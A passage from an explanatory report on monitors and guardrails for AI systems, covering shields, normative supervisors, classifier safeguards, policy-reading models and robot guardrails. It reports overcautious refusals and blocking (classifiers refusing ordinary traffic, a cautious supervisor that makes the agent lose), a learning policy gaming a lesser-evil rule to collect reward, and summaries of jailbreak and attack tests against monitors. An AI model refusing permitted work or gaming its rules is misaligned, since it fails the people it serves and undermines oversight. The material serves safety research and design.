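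The shield therefore lets the robot go from 3 to 4 only while there is no bed in the corridor. If a bed appears in square 1 while the robot is at the cupboard, the shield blocks the action "stay" and the robot has to leave at once. A monitor that checked only the next step would let the robot wait until the bed reached square 2, when the robot might be unable to get out. A fail-safe that halted the robot when the bed appeared would create the same danger.

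### Vetoes, substitutes and the guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the policy. A shield placed before the policy vetoes unsafe actions by giving the policy a list of safe ones to choose from. A shield placed after the policy replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, which works even if the policy is already trained and has no information about the shield.

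The replacement is safe only in the sense that it obeys the rule. Suppose the bed is in 1 and a robot in 3 tries to go to 4. Staying put and entering the alcove are both safe, and the basic algorithm picks one arbitrarily. In an improved version, the policy ranks the actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The shield chooses an action itself only if every ranked action is unsafe.

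The paper's example is a 100-litre water tank. Whenever the controller opens or closes the valve, it must leave it that way for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres per second can flow in. The shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add 6 litres. The combined game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

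If the following conditions hold, a shield prevents every violation of its rule, no matter how bad the policy is:

- The model allows for everything that can really happen. If staff start running and the bed covers two squares in a step, it can hit a robot that is on its way from 4 to 3.
- The labels are correct. If the camera misses the bed, the shield uses the wrong row of the table.
- The robot starts in a safe state, and its motors do what the shield permits.
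- Any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "Leave the route within 30 steps" meets this condition, but "restock the cupboard eventually" does not. A robot that stays in the alcove forever satisfies the shield.

Under the first condition, any event that the model rules out counts as a win for the system in the game, because the designers only want the shield to work in environments that match the model. After such an event, the shield permits every action, so one bed moving faster than the model allows would switch off the protection without warning. A sensible designer would have the shield alert a person when this happens.

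Making the model more cautious can also stop the robot from doing its job. If the designers allow the bed to move up to two squares per step, the robot can never be sure of getting out of square 4 in time, so the new shield never lets it in and the cupboard stays empty. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, but only relative to the model. A shield blocks an action whenever the model shows that it could make a violation unavoidable, even if the chance of that is one in a million.

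The shielding experiments used robots in small grids, a simulated car, the water tank and *Seaquest*, a video game about a submarine. The shielded agents broke no rules, performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. However, the grid experiments used exact models, and in *Seaquest* the shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen level directly from the game's software. As with the ethical governor, the experiments did not address how a system would recognise the facts.

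### A supervisor for Pac-Man

A shield is awkward for norms with exceptions, or for duties that arise only after a violation. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that uses a deontic logic in which one rule can override another. The monitor works out what the norms require at every step while the system runs, so designers can change a norm without retraining the policy.

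The researchers tested it on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers added a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts. The logic has no built-in concept of eating, so they also wrote rules defining it. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is vulnerable and within one square of the cell to the north.

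At each step, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and a list of possible moves. A theorem prover derives which moves the norms forbid, and the policy picks the best of the rest. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, repeated the test with more games and a policy that had trained for longer. These are the results for a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts:

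| Test | Games | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, no supervisor | 100 | 1.70 | 87% | 1,504 |
| 2021, with supervisor | 100 | 0.00 | 92% | 1,212 |
| 2022, no supervisor | 1,000 | 1.74 | 90.9% | 1,608 |
| 2022, with supervisor | 1,000 | 0.043 | 90.7% | 1,210 |

The supervisor hardly affected how often Pac-Man won, and the score fell mainly because Pac-Man earned fewer points from eating ghosts. Pac-Man ate no ghosts in the 2021 games and about 43 in the 1,000 games of 2022, which was still over 97% fewer than without the supervisor. In those remaining cases, the supervisor had flagged every move that Pac-Man could make.

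### When every option is flagged

Nearly all these violations happened in narrow passages with a vulnerable ghost on each side. Moving either way could mean eating a ghost, and so could standing still, because a ghost might walk into Pac-Man. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. It takes each move in turn, assumes that Pac-Man has to make it, and calculates a score:

score = norms applied − norms defeated

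A norm counts as defeated if the move violates it. The supervisor passes the highest-scoring moves to the policy, which chooses among them. In the narrow passage, all the moves can tie, in which case the policy chooses which ghost to eat.

To break such ties, Neufeld and colleagues added a duty that applies only after a violation. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They tested this on a recorded case with one ghost to the east and another around a corner to the north-west. Moving east or west now broke two norms and stopping broke only one, so the supervisor recommended only stopping.

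The score gives every norm the same weight, which is fine in a game but would be dangerous on a hospital ward. If the robot had to choose between giving a patient the wrong medicine, which breaks one norm, and blocking an exit and delivering late, which breaks two, the score would favour giving the wrong medicine. The ranking of principles that Dennis and colleagues used for their aircraft would prevent this, because it counts one grave violation as worse than any number of minor ones.

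If breaking a norm earns a high reward, a policy that is still learning may also come to exploit the lesser evil by getting into situations where it cannot avoid a violation. In one variant of the game, Pac-Man's first violation lifted the ban on eating ghosts for the rest of that game. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points led the policy into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost.

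Avoiding the trap would be better. The supervisor records every violation, so designers can see where traps occur and forbid Pac-Man from going there. The 2022 paper tested a "cautious" version that put the power pellets off limits so the ghosts would never become edible. Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. An even more cautious version closed off whole regions of the maze that contained necessary food, and Pac-Man lost every game.

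The cautious version failed partly because the policy did not take the ban into account. When the policy chose to move towards a power pellet, the supervisor vetoed the move. Sometimes the policy's second choice was to stop, so the same thing happened at the next step, and Pac-Man could stand there until a ghost ate it. A delivery robot whose policy kept choosing to enter a forbidden room could get stuck outside it in the same way.

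*Pac-Man*'s traps also show a general limit of checking one move at a time. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a supervisor may allow a legal action that makes a later violation unavoidable. A shield prevents this if its model is correct. The two methods could work together, with a shield enforcing simple physical rules, such as staying out of the way of beds, and a supervisor handling norms with exceptions and follow-up duties.

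### From vetoes to penalties

Later work in this line mostly moves the norms into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the supervisor's verdicts to punish the agent during training, and *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) refines such techniques. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes violations in temporal logic and attaches a penalty to each.

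Restraining bolts can handle exceptions and duties that arise after a violation, but designers must find the right penalties by trial and error. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) adds that the bolts need retraining whenever a norm changes and do not guarantee the fewest possible violations. A 2025 version calculated the penalties needed to enforce a strict order of priority among norms, using up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a modest environment.

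In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) extended restraining bolts to neural networks and searched for suitable penalties by testing samples. Under the vegan norm, their agents ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game. This is better than the supervisor's 0.02 to 0.04, although the mazes were different. The new one was smaller, which the researchers say makes ghosts harder to avoid.

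Another test used two conflicting norms. The one with priority required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, and the other forbade eating ghosts at all. The better of two learning algorithms broke the priority norm in about 4% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one ghost needed to comply. The other algorithm broke the priority norm in about 41% of games and won only 18% of them.

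Strict priorities can also keep a system from acting at all. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk, so the car stays in the garage. The researchers therefore accept slightly more violations of an important norm if this greatly reduces violations of a lesser one. In one of their tests, enforcing the stricter order improved compliance with the top norm only marginally and made compliance with the other much worse.

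Training penalties make violations rare, but they are not a fail-safe, because nothing blocks a violation that the finished policy still proposes. A hospital could reasonably train its robot with penalties and keep a separate monitor for the cases that training misses.

### Asking a person

When the monitor cannot tell which option is least bad, it can ask a person. Spielberg and Azaria (2021), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, propose that an agent ask for permission only before critical (potentially harmful) actions. A model rates each action's criticality from 0 to 1, and the agent asks whenever the rating exceeds a threshold.

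The model can flag an action without deciding whether it is harmful. "Add some detergent to the laundry" may score as high as "add some detergent to the salad" because detergent is dangerous. Spielberg and Azaria accept this false alarm because telling the two actions apart would take more intelligence than the model has. Actions that combine a destructive verb with a valuable object, such as smashing a laptop, also score high. Some harmful instructions, such as putting a baby on a balcony in freezing weather, contain no suspicious words, so the owner can also list people and objects that the system must always ask about.

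To set the threshold, the designers ask several people whether each action in a sample should require permission, and go by the majority. They then choose the highest threshold that still flags a given share of the actions that require permission, such as 95%. If 40 of 200 sampled actions require permission, at least 38 must score above the threshold. The agent could carry out up to two of the 40 without asking.

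This procedure limits the share of misses but not the number of false alarms. Spielberg and Azaria also suggest that designers may reuse the model's training data, which would probably make the threshold look better than it is. They describe the model only in outline, so there are no results on how well it works or how people cope with the questions. If each question took half a minute, a nurse would spend more than seven hours a day answering the 864 daily false alarms in the earlier example, and would probably start approving requests without reading them.

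If the person rejects an action, either the person or the agent has to suggest another. The agent may need several attempts, which matters little when a household robot is making dinner. In the corridor with the bed, however, the robot has one step to leave square 4, so an alert is useful only if the robot moves first and asks afterwards. In general, designers have to decide what the robot does while it waits and what happens if nobody answers.

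### Stopping and repairing

A shutdown is the right response when the designers no longer trust the system to choose any action. Arnold and Scheutz's ethical core, for example, hands control to a small program that brings the robot to a safe halt. That program needs a list of places where halting is safe, and in the corridor example the list contains only the alcove. The robot can pass through all four squares before the bed arrives without breaking the rule, but it can't stay in any of them indefinitely. To shut down safely, it must therefore go to the alcove before stopping, which requires working motors, navigation and sensors.

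For some faults, the appropriate response is a repair. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) describes software agents that check their own behaviour against rules in temporal logic as they run. Each rule can include a countermeasure for when the agent breaks it, either an ordinary action, such as sending an obstruction alert, or a change to the agent itself, such as replacing a faulty software component. This keeps the system working, but the agent suspends its other activities during a check. A badly damaged agent may also be unable to repair itself, so an independent monitor would still need the power to stop it.

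If the motors fail in square 4, no program can move the robot out of the way, and the only choice left is whether its brakes engage. On a ramp they should, just as a train's brakes should when something goes wrong. In a level emergency route, it is safer to let the wheels roll freely so that a porter can push the robot into the alcove.

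## Language models that check conduct against a written policy

Until now, somebody has had to turn the hospital's norms into labels, formulas or tables before a monitor could use them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists in 2009 thought they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English". That obstacle is mostly gone, because designers can now write a policy in ordinary prose and have a language model judge another system's inputs, outputs or planned actions against it.

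Suppose the delivery robot also answers patients' questions, and its written policy includes the sentence "You may explain what a medicine is for, but do not advise anyone to change a dose". A patient asks whether she can take her evening tablet early. No programmer has prepared a label for this question, but a language model can probably recognise that it is about changing a dose. The monitor could flag the question, or flag only an answer that advises a change.

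This design is top-down in that anyone at the hospital can read the sentence, argue about it and change it. But the monitor learned what "advise" means from its training data, and nobody wrote that meaning down. So a manager who edits the sentence doesn't know exactly which answers the monitor will now block.

What a language model has already learned affects how well it applies a written policy. In an experiment at Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) trained monitors from three versions of one language model, using the same data generated from the same written policy. The version with no previous training in how to behave became the best monitor. A version already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless did worse, probably because it had learned a different standard of harm. For example, it may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful,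 while the written policy covered only chemical weapons.

### Training a classifier from the text

Anthropic calls such a written policy a constitution. It also uses the word in Constitutional AI, a method for training the main model itself, but the classifiers are separate from that model. Sharma and colleagues published an example policy about chemical weapons, with a list of forbidden topics and a much longer list of permitted ones. The forbidden list includes acquiring or producing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted list includes the chemistry of cooking and batteries, making a sandwich, and creating counterfeit money. Counterfeiting is on the permitted list because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons, and other safeguards have to deal with other crimes.

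A language model writes example questions and answers for the topics on both lists. Other programs translate and paraphrase these to add variety, and the designers train the classifiers on the result. The finished classifiers don't read the lists, so adding a topic has no effect until Anthropic generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

One classifier checks the user's question before the main model answers. A second reads the answer as the main model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From the part written so far, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if this probability exceeds a threshold. It has to stop the answer before the harmful part appears, and in a test on about 10,000 outputs from attacks, it acted too late in 1.17% of cases.

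The paper's two main results come from different systems. The first system was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to try to defeat by getting it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a successful method. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours. None of the methods in their 113 reports obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One apparent success was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which was slow to act on a flag. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

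The second system used smaller models and the written policy on chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Without classifiers, the same model blocked 14%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version is much more practical, but its jailbreak results come from automated attacks. The thousands of hours of human effort are only weak evidence of how well it resists jailbreaks.

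Some users are also refused more often than the average rate suggests. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level set. They blocked 3.4% of everyday chemistry questions from real users, in addition to the 3.6% that the main model had already declined. A hospital pharmacist would therefore see many more false alarms than a patient who asks about visiting hours. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

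The list of permitted topics helped prevent false alarms, and without the examples generated from it, the classifiers also became much worse at stopping attacks. This happened because designers set the threshold so that nearly all harmless questions pass. If a classifier gives high scores to harmless questions about batteries, they have to raise the threshold, and then more of the dangerous questions pass too. The hospital's written policy should therefore include "you may explain what a medicine is for", even though no monitor would ever enforce it.

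### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made two main changes to this design. First, the classifier judges each answer together with the question. "Yes, two of them is fine" could be harmless advice about biscuits or harmful advice about sleeping pills, and a classifier that reads only the answer cannot tell which.

Second, a linear probe screens all traffic. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. This takes almost no extra compute, since the main model has already computed the activations. In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system used a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

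In the table below, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Costs are relative to the earlier design.

| System | Cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
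| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is large and convincing. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the last row has only one vulnerability. If the final system were as vulnerable as the earlier design, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many queries, but there would still be roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester in the paid programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against either two-stage system. However, experts working outside the programme found such methods against the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

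Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But they also measured a rate of 0.073% for the earlier design after adjusting its thresholds, so most of the improvement did not come from the new architecture. The rate also includes both correct and mistaken refusals. At the low base rates discussed earlier, most of these refusals could be false alarms even in a very good system.

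The probe also helps with the problem of shared errors. Its scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining it with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. However, the probe is less separate from the model it guards because it depends on that model's internals, so designers who replace the model also need a new probe.

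### Reading the policy at the time of use

A hospital that changes its rules every few months may not want to retrain a classifier each time. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and use to check text against a written policy. The user supplies the policy and the text, and the model reasons in words about whether the text violates the policy before giving its verdict. If the hospital edits its policy, the model can apply the new version the same day without retraining.

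OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on a test with several written policies at once. GPT-5, a far larger general model, got 43.2%, and an internal OpenAI system called Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy, which lowers the scores. For example, a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right about 46% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy could be higher or lower than 92.6%.

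Both models had an F1 score of 82.9% on an older set of moderation examples. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the models would have missed about one violation in six, and about one flag in six would have been wrong. OpenAI does not report the two rates separately, so a hospital could not tell from the score whether to expect too many flags or too few.

The models also write out their reasoning, which should help a person check a flag. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. A nurse who reads "this violates the rule on doses" should therefore check that the policy contains such a rule.

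According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than models that read a written policy, and reading the policy every time is slow and expensive. OpenAI recommends the approach for nuanced subjects, for developers who lack examples, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

### What the companies run

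Both companies use a check that needs little computing power to select content for one that needs more. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner will assess. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait for it. OpenAI can still intervene if it finds something unsafe, but by then the user may have read the answer. This delay is tolerable if the answer contains an insult, but much less so if it contains unsafe dosing advice. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

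Anthropic tested its probe and classifier on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, running them alongside the service to see what they would do. Fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that the probe passed on would have ended in a refusal. Classifiers were still among Anthropic's usual safeguards in July 2026, although they were off during the security tests described earlier.

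### Rules for agents that use websites

A chatbot's answer can mostly be judged by itself, but an agent may break a rule through a series of harmless-looking steps, such as opening a customer's record, copying an address and pasting it into a public form. Chen, Kang and Li (2025) built *ShieldAgent*, a monitor for agents that work on websites. It converts written policies into formal rules in advance, then uses language models to check whether each rule's conditions hold.

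1. A language model extracts individual rules from documents such as company handbooks and translates them into temporal logic.
2. It rewrites vague rules so that a program can check them, and merges duplicates. People may review the result.
3. The system groups the rules by the actions they concern and learns a weight for each from examples of safe and unsafe conduct.
4. When the agent is about to act, the monitor retrieves the relevant rules. It searches the history and the current page for the facts it needs, then checks each rule with ordinary code.
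5. It combines the results into a verdict and names any rules that the action would violate.

The last step is less strict than it sounds. The monitor compares two possible worlds, one where the agent acts and one where it doesn't. Each world's probability is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules that hold in it. The action is allowed if

P(agent acts) − P(agent does not act) ≥ ε

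where the designers choose ε.

Suppose an agent orders medicines for the hospital. One rule, with a weight of 2, forbids orders without a pharmacist's approval. Another, with a weight of 3, requires an order when stock is low. Stock is low, and the pharmacist is at lunch and can't approve an order. If the only two possible worlds are one with the order and one without it, the probability of the first is e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 0.73, which exceeds the probability of the second by about 0.46. The monitor reports the broken rule but allows the order if ε is 0, and blocks the order if ε is 0.5, because the difference is then smaller than ε.

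This brings back the problem from the start of the report, where a fast delivery earned enough points to outweigh the penalty for blocking an exit. Chen and colleagues had a reason for using weights, since a language model will extract some rules wrongly, and treating every rule as absolute could cause many false alarms. But if a hospital has a rule that must never be broken, it should not include that rule in the weighted sum.

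The researchers tested the monitor on recordings of an agent manipulated into breaking rules and on safe recordings. The table averages their results over two kinds of manipulation. The baselines used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Method | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Broken rules identified | Model queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give GPT-4o the whole written policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 s |
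| Ask GPT-4o about each rule in turn | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 s |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 s |

Asking about each rule separately finds more violations than asking about all the rules at once, but it increases the risk of false alarms because a single flag marks the whole recording as a violation. With 20 rules and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, about 18% of recordings with no violations would be flagged. ShieldAgent avoids much of this risk by checking only the rules relevant to the action. It identified 90.1% of the broken rules, which is different from catching 90.1% of the unsafe recordings.

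The results were less encouraging when the monitor ran live and the agent could correct itself after each warning. The share of completed shopping tasks that complied with the written policy rose from 46.8% to 65.3%. On GitLab, a site where programmers manage code, it rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. This was better than any other method in the test, but about half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke a rule. The average time of half a minute is also far too long for a delivery robot with a bed coming towards it.

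### Written policies for robots

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that anyone can think of every rule a robot needs, so they have models produce the rules from examples. One model takes a photograph of an ordinary room and suggests a worrying change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator makes the change, and the first model then proposes good and bad actions for the new scene, with rules to prevent the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw on the table led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

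Other steps merge thousands of such rules into a document short enough to use. This reverses the usual meaning of bottom-up, because the learning produces an explicit text that people can edit before a robot gets it. Local editing matters because workplaces need different rules. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever a person comes near, but a hospital robot that did this would struggle to make its deliveries.

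To test written policies, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark from such pictures, from hospital injury reports and from moral dilemmas. A model receives a situation, an instruction and a written policy, and has to determine whether the instruction violates the policy. Whether "place finger under this" is acceptable, for example, depends entirely on the picture. The researchers compare the model's answer with people's judgement of whether the instruction was undesirable.

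With the best policy, the model agreed with people in 84.3% of cases, more than with policies written by people or with no written policy. It still disagreed in nearly one case in six, and the figure gives an overcautious error, such as refusing to fetch a glass of water, the same weight as a dangerous one, such as handing a child a knife.

The researchers also sketch a "safety brain", a protected module that would check every instruction from the robot's main model before it reached the motors. This is almost exactly the fail-safe this report describes, but they built only some secondary checks against the written policy.

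### From general rules to a particular room

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built a separate monitor, RoboGuard, and tested it on a real wheeled robot. Its written policy had three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. A language model reads these rules together with a description of the robot's abilities and a map of the places and objects around it. It reasons step by step about what each rule means in that setting and writes the result in temporal logic. The model never receives the user's request, so a malicious user cannot influence it directly.

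A conventional program then compares the robot's plan with these formulas. If the map contains an emergency exit, the formulas might include "always not go to the exit". None of the three rules mentions exits, so the language model has to infer that blocking one could hurt people. A plan to park at the exit fails the check, and the program replaces it with one that satisfies the formulas.

The experiments tested seven harmful tasks, including blocking an exit during an emergency, hitting a person and entering a forbidden area. Under an automated attack, the robot's planner carried out 92.3% of harmful plans without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The figure with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker also had full access to RoboGuard's internal state. In trials with the real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

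RoboGuard also allowed all of the safe tasks, but there were only ten, and they involved locating objects and inspecting harmless areas. We can infer little from them about how often it would block safe tasks on a busy ward. A check took one query and about 4,300 tokens, which is low for these systems. The step-by-step reasoning was worth the extra computation, since removing it raised the share of harmful plans that got through from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of tests.

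Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas. As with the aircraft's emergency landings, the proof is only as good as its inputs. All the failures occurred because the language model wrote the wrong formulas or left one out. It sometimes had to infer, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. An accurate map is just as important. In one trial, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no restriction and let the robot explore. Once the robot had detected a person, RoboGuard added a formula that stopped it from approaching. If the robot had failed to detect the person, RoboGuard would not have added that formula.

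### How wording changes a verdict

A sensible rule can forbid every available option in a particular case. Sermanet and colleagues imagine a robot that has to perform life-saving surgery under Asimov's First Law, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. An incision is an injury, so the robot may refuse to operate. But if it refuses, the patient dies through its inaction, which the law also forbids. A monitor that applied the law literally would have to flag both the surgery and the refusal.

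The researchers let a language model amend the law, and it introduced the idea of minimising harm. That permits the operation. Unfortunately, it could also permit a robot to kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. A designer might try to rule this out by mentioning consent. Here is how a fairly literal reader would judge three actions under four versions of the clause about injury:

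| A robot may not injure a human being... | Operation the patient agreed to | Emergency operation on an unconscious patient | Killing one person to save five |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no exception) | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| unless this minimises harm | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| except in treatment the patient has agreed to | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| except in treatment the patient has agreed to or, in an emergency, would agree to | No flag | No flag | Flag |

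The last version gives the answers that most people would want, but it adds a judgement that is hard to make. Whether someone "has agreed to" something can sometimes be checked by looking for a signature on a form, but to decide what an unconscious stranger "would agree to", the monitor has to predict what that person wants using only its training. The first version was clear but wrong, and each revision improves the text while leaving more of the verdict to the learned part of the monitor.

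Sermanet and colleagues automated this kind of repair. A language model generates a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, writes an amendment to fix it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. Amendments raised one generated policy's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%, so wording can matter a great deal. After ten rounds, though, the rules tended to be wordy and very general.

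Sermanet and colleagues point out that a short, general policy relies more on the good intentions of the model that interprets it, which is a reason not to let policies become too general. In their tests, long and detailed policies held up better when that model was hostile. A hostile model has much less room to misinterpret "Do not stop in front of an emergency exit" than "do what is best for the patients".

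A hospital could keep a file of borderline cases with agreed answers and run all of them through the monitor whenever someone edits the written policy. It should also run them when it changes the language model, since a new model may apply the same wording differently. The file should include cases that the edit was not meant to affect. Testing the second version of the First Law only on surgery, for example, would have missed the problems it caused in other cases.

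## How the ethical model and the learned preference model work together

A monitor checks actions chosen by a different component, which in the hospital robot is a policy learned from nurses' ratings. The designers still have to decide how the preference score and the ethical assessment together determine what the robot does.

### Three formulas

Let R be the score that the learned preference model gives an action, and V the number of violations that the ethical model expects from it. E[ ] stands for the average over many runs. Designers can join the two in three main ways:

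1. Filter actions at run time. Choose the action with the highest R among those with V ≤ t, where t is the most risk the monitor lets through.
2. Subtract a penalty during training. Train the policy to maximise E[R − λV], where λ is the price of one violation.
3. Set a limit during training. Train the policy to maximise E[R] subject to E[V] ≤ d, where d is the average number of violations the designers will accept.

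For example, the robot may wait for its next job in one of three places. If it waits beside the exit, passing trolleys push it into the emergency route one time in five.

| Waiting place | R | V |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the exit | 10 | 1 |
| Beside the exit | 8 | 0.2 |
| Linen room | 5 | 0 |

With t = 0.1, the filter removes both places near the exit and the robot waits in the linen room, for a score of 5.

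With a penalty of λ = 10, the exit is worth 0, the spot beside it 6 and the linen room 5, so the robot learns to wait beside the exit. It would choose the exit itself if λ were below 2.5, and the linen room if λ were above 15.

With a limit of d = 0.1, the best policy waits beside the exit half the time and in the linen room the other half. It earns 6.5 on average and commits 0.1 violations, the most allowed.

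The methods differ more when the preference model changes. Suppose new ratings raise the exit's score from 10 to 30. The filter still sends the robot to the linen room. Under the penalty, the exit now scores 20, so the robot parks there every time. Under the limit, the robot parks at the exit one time in ten and otherwise uses the linen room. It still averages 0.1 violations, but the violations are now deliberate, because the preference model determines where the robot uses its allowance.

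To provide this stability, the filter needs a working monitor with correct labels for as long as the robot runs. The other two methods require no further resources after training, but they do not block anything.

Engineers often implement the limit as a penalty that adjusts itself. After each round of training, the program measures the average number of violations v and updates the penalty:

λ ← λ + η(v − d)

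Here η controls the size of the adjustment, and λ can't fall below zero. If the robot commits more violations than the limit allows, λ rises, and if it commits fewer, λ falls. With the original scores, λ would settle around 15, where waiting beside the exit and waiting in the linen room are worth the same.

Turning a rule into a penalty also changes the kind of judgement the ethical model makes. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain that good and bad come in degrees, whereas right and wrong do not. The rule "Never block an emergency route" makes blocking one wrong, but a penalty of 10 makes it only somewhat bad. A filter keeps the rule's original meaning. So does the method in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which searches for the highest-utility policy among those that satisfy the norms,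 though it does not yet handle conflicting norms.

### Averages and bad nights

A limit on the average number of violations allows very uneven behaviour. A robot that blocks one exit every night averages one violation a night, and so does a robot that blocks none for nine nights and ten on the tenth. If a fire breaks out on the tenth night, the second robot's earlier good behaviour does not make anyone safer.

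Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested this in Craftax, a survival game. In one task, killing a harmless animal such as a cow is a violation, and the agent can grow plants to eat instead. In another, the agent may harvest eight units of wood per game, and every further unit is a violation. They compared fixed penalties and a self-adjusting limit with a formula that judges each game separately:

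U = g(v) × R − c × v

R is now the score for the whole game, v is the number of violations in it, and c is a small penalty for each one. The factor g(v) is almost 1 while the game stays within its budget of violations and almost 0 once it goes over. With a budget of one violation and c = 1, a game that scores 30 is worth 30 with no violations, about 29 with one and about −2 with two, and good conduct in the next game can't make up for the loss.

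Singh and colleagues found that the methods differed in the worst tenth of games, although they looked the same on a plot of average score against average violations. Among agents with similar average scores and a budget of one violation, these games averaged 1.04 violations with the per-game formula, 1.14 with the limit and 2.20 with a fixed penalty weight. The per-game formula did not lower the average score.

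Still, the gap between 1.04 and 1.14 is small, and each setting had only three training runs. The result is a much stronger argument against fixed penalties than against limits. The researchers did not test a filter, and they say their formula does not guarantee a clean game.

### Comparing two orderings

None of these formulas measures how far people's preferences are from their ethics in the first place. Rossi and Mattei (2019), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe a design that does. It uses CP-nets, which are sets of conditional preferences such as "if the car is a convertible, I prefer red". A CP-net generates an ordering of the possible decisions, in which some pairs may remain unranked. One CP-net holds the user's preferences and another holds the ethical priorities, and the agent then proceeds in two steps:

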